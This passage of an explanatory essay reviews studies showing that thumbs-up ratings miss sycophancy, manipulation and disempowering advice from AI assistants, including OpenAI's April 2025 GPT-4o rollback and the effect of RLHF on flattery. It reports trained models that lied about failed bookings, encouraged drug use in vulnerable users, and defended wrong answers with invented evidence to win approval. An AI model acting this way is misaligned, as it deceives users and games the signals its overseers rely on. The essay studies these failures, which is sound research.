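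A transcript rarely shows what the boyfriend is like or what the woman truly values, so the team mainly measured a conversation's *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. A smaller model first removed conversations where distortion was hardly a concern, such as technical work. A large Claude model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

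The team first applied this method to 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as moderate | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude supports a questionable belief or fails to challenge a misperception | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user regularly relies on Claude to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
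| Action | The user hands over some significant decisions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

The team then graded over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so it can't be explained just by people rating some subjects, such as relationships, more kindly than others, such as coding. Among rated conversations, those with a thumbs-up are therefore slightly more likely to be potentially harmful than those with a thumbs-down.

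When there were signs that harm had happened, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average for value judgments and actions. It stayed above average for reality distortion, even though these users had adopted false beliefs and some had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

Anthropic says users like such exchanges in the moment but tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. That description is accurate, but the method partly guarantees the result. The model often identified a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. It identified an adopted belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people write when they are pleased. The low ratings therefore show that users complain once they know something has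 gone wrong, but they don't show that people who act on bad advice usually find out.

Few users seem to come back and say they discovered that a conversation had harmed them. Sharma and colleagues' figures imply that signs of actual harm appeared in about 10% of conversations with at least moderate potential for reality distortion, and in about 2% of those with the same potential for action distortion. Most of the others may have done no harm. But someone who sends a message that ends a friendship may never reopen the chat where Claude wrote it, so the team regards its figures as a lower bound.

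They also point out several weaknesses in the comparison with ratings. Users chose whether to rate. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a woman might click thumbs-up because of an hour of good advice about her job, not the five minutes about her boyfriend. Nobody knows how she would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

The high ratings are also hard to interpret because two of the three definitions depend largely on what the user does. People who already trust Claude are more likely to ask it for moral verdicts and to click thumbs-up, so their trust could explain the ratings even if they would have liked a more careful answer just as much. This problem affects reality distortion less, because its definition is about what Claude says.

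The automatic grading is also hard to assess. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

Even so, if users had found this kind of conduct obvious and unpleasant, their ratings should have dropped somewhere, and they didn't. The study is good evidence that thumbs ratings fail to identify these conversations, but weaker evidence that users liked them because of the distortion.

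### Does a preference model notice?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model* (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which were disempowering. If the user asked for a moral verdict, for instance, simply giving one counted as disempowering, while helping the user work out their own values did not.

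The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. The larger N is, the more the preference model affects the result. Suppose half the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering and N is 4. A model that always scored disempowering replies lower would select one only when all four were disempowering, which happens 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% of the time. A model that always scored them higher would select one 94% of the time, and a model that favored neither kind would select one 50% of the time.

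Anthropic's preference model gave much the same result as the one with no preference: the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as N grew. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had also trained the model for honesty and harmlessness. But developers could not rely on it to filter out such replies.

An average can also hide strong preferences that cancel out, for example if the model gives high scores to flattery about a user's novel and low scores to flattery about a conspiracy theory. The prompts were also artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes gave different labels to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

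### Advice about quarrels

Unlike Anthropic's data, an experiment can show how users would have rated a different reply, because researchers decide which reply each person gets. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and participants read a reply that either agreed with that judgment or endorsed the participant's behavior. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the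 same title, say they looked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts so that people's views could change without much distress.

The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | Their own quarrel (800 people) |
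|---|---|---|---|
| How much they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, sycophantic advice made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologize or change their behavior, and they rated it more highly. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those given critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

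The tone of the advice didn't change how much it influenced people's judgment of the quarrel. People who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. So a low rating doesn't show that the user resisted bad advice.

In the imagined quarrels, the effect was arguably harmful, because other people had judged the participant to be in the wrong. In the real quarrels, nobody had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. But the sycophantic chatbot took their side whatever they had done, so its support gave them no good reason to feel more certain that they were right.

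The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read a neutral reply as an endorsement. This leaves open whether participants rewarded the flattering adviser or punished the critical one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides some evidence by including an ordinary assistant, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. The study compared it with three versions of the same model that were instructed to be "objective" (putting accuracy before agreement), mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic.

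In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to change its answers to factual questions. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy issues, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version |
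| Ordinary | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | Not significantly different from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Not significantly different from the ordinary version |

This suggests that disagreement lowers people's ratings of an assistant more than extra flattery raises them. But the ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, and with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its independence. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

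But a developer who relied on the ratings would have had no reason to prefer the version that kept 59.6% of its answers correct to the worst version, which kept 8.7% correct.

Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments had shown a causal effect but raised questions about method and interpretation. In a reply with the same title, Cheng's team conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

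This matters for the claim that AI models agree *too much*. A friend comforting someone after a quarrel will probably take their side more often than a mediator would, and neither is obviously the right standard for an assistant. It matters much less for the experiments, which compared two groups given different advice and did not use a human baseline to measure the effect.

### When researchers tell an assistant to manipulate

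People who want comfort may like an assistant that takes their side, but presumably nobody wants one that secretly manipulates them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether people's opinions of a chatbot reveal such manipulation, using 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. It was also told to use manipulative techniques, such as appealing to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent information in the other half.

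Another model checked the policy conversations for eight such techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not.

The table shows what share of the people who started on the side opposite the chatbot's ended up on its side. It also shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the chatbot was helpful and that it gave them a balanced and objective perspective.

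| Topic and instructions | Changed sides | "Helpful" | "Balanced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, argue only | 46% | 4.25 | 3.70 |
| Policy, manipulate | 49% | 4.24 | 3.50 |
| Finance, argue only | 62% | 3.90 | 3.56 |
| Finance, manipulate | 65% | 4.06 | 3.47 |
| Health, argue only | 41% | 2.71 | 2.48 |
| Health, manipulate | 55% | 3.16 | 2.64 |

In the policy conversations, manipulative techniques were more than three times as common under one set of instructions as under the other, yet the helpfulness ratings were almost identical. The balance ratings differed by 0.20. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since with nearly 1,200 people in each group the standard error of the difference is about 0.05. Asking users about a specific quality seems to have revealed a difference that their general ratings of helpfulness did not.

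Manipulative instructions did not reliably lower ratings, though. In the health conversations, people found the chatbot with those instructions more helpful and more balanced than the other one, and it changed more minds. This may be because the other health chatbot was duller. People called it more repetitive, and a livelier conversation could have raised the scores on every question. The team looked for manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is also unclear how much more the health chatbot manipulated people when told to.

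Participants also rated the statement "The AI chatbot's main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself." This was false for everyone, because each chatbot had instructions to promote one option. Yet in the policy and finance conversations, average agreement ranged from 3.50 to 3.82, above the midpoint of 3. An auditor who could read the transcripts but not the instructions might not have noticed that the statement was false either.

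Changing someone's mind is not necessarily harmful, and the funds and supplements did not exist, so nobody could be harmed by buying them. The figures are also group averages, so they show that chatbots that changed many people's minds could get good ratings, but not whether the people who changed their minds gave those ratings.

### Do users notice flattery and manipulation?

Some users do notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study, describes users who concluded that ChatGPT's feedback was meaningless because it would support any position. Some lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and said it had helped them, so recognizing flattery does not always lead to a complaint.

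Other people notice the agreement but misread it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot that shifted its position towards theirs. Some found it less credible or complained that it added nothing to the argument. But one man thought it "totally fine" for an AI to adjust when the user has valid arguments. He took the shift as a sign that his arguments were good, although the chatbot would have shifted in response to bad ones too.

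Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called sycophantic advisers "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured this, the more objective people thought their adviser was, the more its sycophancy affected their judgment. Something similar may happen in political conversations. According to Naveed and Fain, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic ones made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

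A user probably couldn't judge much better from within a single conversation. If she believes she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding, an honest assistant that agrees with her looks the same as a flattering one. To tell them apart, she would have to see what the assistant tells her sister. Naveed and Fain made this comparison for 1,591 conflicts, each written from both sides. The strongly sycophantic version of the assistant told both parties that they were not at fault in 62.7% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary version and 19.4% for the objective one.

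An assistant can also mislead people using only true statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. An ordinary GPT chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what the participant already believed, and 5.9% of the people who used it found the rule. Among people who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" and saw 8, 10, 12 would have had no false statement to report, but would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

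Pressure is easier to notice, as when the companion chatbot in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell study role-played grabbing the user's arm. It may also be less effective. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while attacking other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and a chatbot may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. But if crude pressure does put people off, user reports will be best at catching the least effective manipulation.

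### Which harms do ratings catch?

Users tend to give low ratings when they notice a harm soon, dislike it and blame the assistant for it. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and immediately regrets it meets all three conditions. So does someone whose companion app tries to bully him into staying. Users usually meet them too when an assistant is cold or contemptuous.

Ratings tend not to reflect harm from false beliefs that the user still holds, however severe the harm. In Anthropic's data, even users who had ended relationships or lost money because of such beliefs mostly kept believing them. Ratings also don't reflect gentle manipulation or harm that comes long after the conversation.

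User ratings are an especially poor way to detect harm to other people. If a sycophantic assistant persuades a man that he owes his brother no apology, part of the harm falls on the brother, who has no conversation to rate, while the man may be quite content. An auditor who read only that conversation wouldn't hear the brother's side either, though she might notice that the assistant never asked about it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, and an auditor can check whether a reply does.

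Users can also give low ratings to good conduct. The objective assistant in Naveed and Fain's study was the most accurate under pressure, and people liked it least. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. This difference is uncertain after accounting for the many outcomes tested. Doubt is rarely pleasant, but if the difference is real, some of those people may have had good reason to become less confident.

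### Could a high rating express a wish to defer?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings they found may also reflect people's lasting wish to let someone else decide. They consider deferring to others, as patients do to doctors, disempowering only if it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit their values.

This explanation is quite plausible for some decisions. Suppose a man who dreads writing condolence letters asks Claude to write one, thinks it says what he feels, and sends it. He understands what he delegated and would do it again. His thumbs-up reflects a considered preference, and it would be patronizing to tell him he should have struggled through the letter himself.

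The idea that a highly rated conversation did not harm the user is much less plausible when the conversation leaves them with a false belief. A woman who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her wants to know the answer. If Claude wrongly tells her that he is, she may rate the reply highly, but only because she thinks it is true. Someone who wants comfort rather than the truth can ask for comfort, and then she knows what she is getting.

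Moral verdicts are harder to classify. In conversations with potential for value judgment distortion, nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", so Claude was not forcing its opinions on them. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user asked because they wanted to hand over the judgment, wanted an argument to test their own view against, or hoped to hear "no".

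Surveys about AI assistants in general suggest that many people don't want them to agree automatically. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed chatbot users, who disapproved of nothing more strongly than automatic agreement. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey that asked people what they expect of AI, and truthfulness was the value they mentioned most often. Critics could reply that people are just saying what they think they ought to say, and that their ratings show what they really want.

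People can give either kind of answer without thinking it through. They can make a general statement without having to act on it, and they often rate a conversation without knowing what was wrong with it. A better test would give users the missing information and ask again. Researchers could show the woman how the assistant answered when someone described the same evening from her boyfriend's point of view, then ask whether she still wanted the assistant to decide who was right. If she did, that would be much better evidence that she wanted to defer to it than her original thumbs-up.

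## What happens when an assistant is trained on users' reports?

A company that only reads its users' ratings may get a wrong picture of its assistant. If it also trains the assistant on those ratings, whatever earns good ratings becomes more common, including behavior that has nothing to do with good conduct. The assistant can learn to flatter users without anyone at the company intending it, because users sometimes click thumbs-up on responses that flatter them.

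### Quality and pleasingness

Let *Q* be the quality of a reply, as a reader who had the full record and knew the facts would judge it. Let *F* be its pleasingness, meaning everything else about the reply that earns good reports, such as agreement, compliments or a confident tone. In the simplest model, the report score is the sum of the two:

*S* = *Q* + *F*.

The developer sees only *S*. Whether a high *S* also means a high *Q* depends on how much *Q* and *F* vary between replies and on whether they tend to go together. Let *q* and *f* be their standard deviations and ρ (rho) the correlation between them. If both follow bell curves,

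expected *Q* given *S* = average *Q* + *b* × (*S* − average *S*),

where *b* = (*q*² + ρ*qf*) / (*q*² + *f*² + 2ρ*qf*).

Suppose pleasingness varies twice as much as quality (*q* = 1, *f* = 2) because users notice tone more easily than errors. If the two are independent (ρ = 0), then *b* = 1/5, so each point gained in *S* brings a fifth of a point of quality, and the rest is pleasingness. If they conflict (ρ = −0.6), then *b* = −0.2/2.6 ≈ −0.08, and quality falls slightly as reports improve.

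The table shows the effect of best-of-N sampling with N = 16, where the developer keeps the reply with the highest *S* out of 16. That reply's *S* is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

| | Change in *S* | Change in *Q* | Change in *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +3.95 | +0.79 | +3.16 |
| Conflicting (ρ = −0.6) | +2.85 | −0.22 | +3.07 |

If the developer could select for quality directly, *Q* would rise by 1.77. So in the first case, selecting by ratings gives less than half of that improvement, though this may still be worth having.

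The correlation probably differs between kinds of conversation. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula is pleased when it works, but someone who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother may be most pleased by a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues' participants did rate advice more highly when it took their side. With these standard deviations, quality falls once the correlation is below −0.5. A developer that trained on all its ratings together could get better formulas and worse personal advice, and see only that the average rating had gone up. Collecting more ratings would not help, because it reduces random error but not the effect of a liking for compliments that users share.

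Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result about the way developers actually train assistants. RLHF stands for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the common name for training with a reward model based on people's comparisons. They consider questions in which the user hints at a false belief. Suppose a share *p* of the assistant's replies agree with that belief before training. If the training is light,

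change in *p* ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β (beta) is the strength of the training. Sycophancy rises if agreeing replies earn more on average and falls if they earn less. The size of the change also depends on the starting point. With β = 0.2 and a reward gap of 1, an assistant that agrees half the time will agree about 5 percentage points more often. One that agrees 2% of the time will do so only about 0.4 points more often, because training has little agreement to amplify. Under heavy training, the average gap no longer decides the matter, since a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

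Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The team then used best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N replies. As N grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

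They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question judges the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer replies that share it. They did not test this, but users who rate their own conversations are always judging answers to their own questions.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. To use the feedback, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

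Before release, the update generally did fine on OpenAI's prepared questions. The small number of users who were given it seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it.

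OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, even though a few experts were uneasy about it. It later described that decision as the wrong call. The trial deserved less weight than it got, because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. An assistant trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them in a trial too, whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering.

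By Friday everyone had the new version. It flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company watched early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

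OpenAI monitored user feedback that weekend, so users' complaints helped to expose the fault. A click on a single reply records whether the user liked it, and many users like being told that they are right, but someone who writes to say that ChatGPT has just praised a terrible idea has noticed the flattery. Many more people were using the update by then, so even if only a few of them noticed, OpenAI would have heard from some.

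The update included a thumbs signal and made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, but OpenAI only suspects that the signal caused the sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the thumbs signal by training the same update without it and comparing the two versions, but its account describes no such comparison.

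If OpenAI is right, a thumbs signal can do harm even when it carries useful information. Giving weight to a new signal leaves less for the others, and one of those may be the one that penalizes flattery.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers from a trial look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

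### What researchers had already found

Two experiments published in 2024 showed that training for approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to compare approval with correctness. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program. Human judges had three minutes to assess an answer and ten to assess a program, and they earned more if they judged correctly.

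The team trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programs, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because the human judges mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted: before and after |
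|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing more believable evidence and no longer contradicting themselves. They also wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the judges' tests. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often.

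The formula for *S*, *Q* and *F* gives too optimistic a result here, because it holds only if the relation between approval and quality stays the same during training. In Wen and colleagues' experiments that relation got worse, and the share of programs that people misjudged rose from 31.3% before training to 45.7% afterwards. The models were small and the time limits were short. Judges with more time might have done better, but few chatbot users spend ten minutes checking a reply.

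For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had almost always behaved well.

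The team then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could identify the first group because their background descriptions implied, for instance, that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on that particular clue.

Harm that falls on so few people is hard to find. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would find two such users on average, and 13% of the time would find none (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish this chatbot from the original. Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. When the team used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips.

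All the users in the study were simulated, and its designers had instructed them to reward harmful replies. The study is therefore evidence of how training on such feedback affects an assistant, but not of how many real people would give that feedback. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and their 2% result suggests this, at least in their setting.

### Training on real users' hearts

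A study at Meta used conditions closer to those of an ordinary product. Users of the company's chatbot could react to a reply with a heart, called "Love". Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then tested three versions of the assistant on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

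| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Trained with the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished, which is unlikely to have pleased anyone. *F* can therefore include features that merely happened to appear alongside what users liked.

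Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. At the same time, the helpfulness score fell by 16%, although this score also came from a reward model and may also be flawed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized proper refusals.

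This was much milder than the encouragement of drug use in the simulations. The team had kept safety and helpfulness in the reward, and its real users were presumably less perverse than the simulated ones. But the team measured broad averages, so it could easily have missed a change that affected one user in fifty.

### Are users' preferences really the source?

If people's preferences were the main source of sycophancy, they should usually prefer the more agreeable reply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

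| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers in the role of a user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest on average, and much of it is proper because users are often right, but it is strong in some cases. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered wrong, the more agreeable reply was preferred more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable reply was preferred slightly more often, by 2.3 points. This fits the conjecture that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions, though the collections also differ in the questions people asked and the instructions they received.

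Sycophancy can also increase without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This finding makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation more directly. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three small models, using the copies that developers had published after each stage of training. After training on example replies, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after later training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the larger increases, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from a later stage that rewarded answers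 a computer could check.

These models learned from published data, not from the ratings of a live product's users. However, larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so people's preferences may have influenced the data indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the preferred replies in the data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

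A developer that ignored its users' ratings would probably still have a somewhat sycophantic assistant. But none of this rules out the thumbs signal as a cause of the sycophancy in the April update. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, training amplifies agreement most when the assistant already agrees fairly often, so users' ratings can have a larger effect if an earlier stage of training left the assistant inclined to agree. The test of Anthropic's preference model suggests that not every reward model makes sycophancy worse.

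### Making users easier to please

An assistant can get better reports by changing its replies or by changing the preferences of the person who judges them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens if a developer assumes that people's preferences are fixed even though the assistant can influence them.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see any, and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further one +100. If showing him nothing earns 0, then *n* rounds of conspiracy theories earn a total of

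−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1).

Converting Bob loses 100 over one round, breaks even over two, and produces a net gain over three or more. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings over a long enough period will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. His later ratings are sincere, but the system has caused something like a response shift in him and receives higher total ratings as a result.

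Judging everything by the preferences Bob had at the beginning would not fully solve the problem, because people also change for good reasons. A therapy chatbot that always served a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging the unhealthy thinking he came to get rid of. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences would be worse, because then even the first conspiracy theory would count in the system's favor. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. All of them either reward influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the best choice is often to do nothing.

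Shortening the period over which the system collects rewards helps in Bob's case, because converting him does not increase its total reward within two rounds. But it can make other problems worse, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets clicks but erodes the user's trust over time, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it.

These results concern the behavior that would earn the most reward, which training may never find. When Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten turns, they saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two turns, but they thought their training method was too unstable at that length to be a good test.

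This can also happen more simply, without long conversations. Suppose a company retrains its assistant every few months on fresh ratings. The writer whose assistant praised every draft now gives candid replies low ratings. Her ratings make the next version a little gentler, and that version shapes the standard she uses to rate the one after it. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not undo such a change, because a person whose preferences have changed may ask for more of the same.

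### When doctors and hospitals depend on satisfied patients

Medicine has used satisfaction as a target for much longer. US health plans have used patient surveys to help determine doctors' pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for recent back pain. Patients often ask for such services and are happier when they get them, but the services may help them little and do some harm.

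Their own study used a national survey of 51,946 American adults and divided them into four groups by satisfaction with their doctors. Compared with the least satisfied group, the most satisfied had 8.8% higher medical spending the following year and 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Among the 36,428 people for whom the team had data on deaths, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of almost four years. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5% to 53%.

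The team adjusted for age, income, illness, earlier medical care and other factors, but people were not randomly assigned to be satisfied. The excess risk rose to 44% when the team left out people in poor health with several chronic diseases. It should have fallen if the association arose because seriously ill people rely more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. The survey questions give a better reason for doubt. Four of the five asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. It seems unlikely that being listened to would raise anyone's risk of death, so if satisfaction did harm, it was probably through something that often accompanies it, such as unnecessary treatment. In a letter titled *Satisfied to Death* (2012), Friedberg, Safran and Schneider gave several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

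Studies that compare hospitals tend to find the opposite. Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes one in which hospitals with better patient ratings had lower death and readmission rates. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that major surgery at better-rated hospitals cost Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, about $2,700 less per patient.

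Both sets of findings could be right. Better-run hospitals may have patients who are both healthier and more satisfied. But within one hospital, a patient who gets every scan he asks for may be more satisfied and no healthier. A survey could therefore be useful for choosing a hospital but a bad guide to what a doctor should do for the next patient.

The best-known worry about using satisfaction as a target concerns opioids. According to *Virtual reality for management of pain in hospitalized patients*, the standard US hospital survey asked patients "how often was your pain well controlled?" and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Medicare adjusts its payments to hospitals partly by their survey results, which made up 30% of a hospital's performance score in the 2014 fiscal year, according to slides from UCLA. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid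 epidemic*, several clinicians said this policy had encouraged inappropriate opioid use, and one described pressure to control pain whatever the dose.

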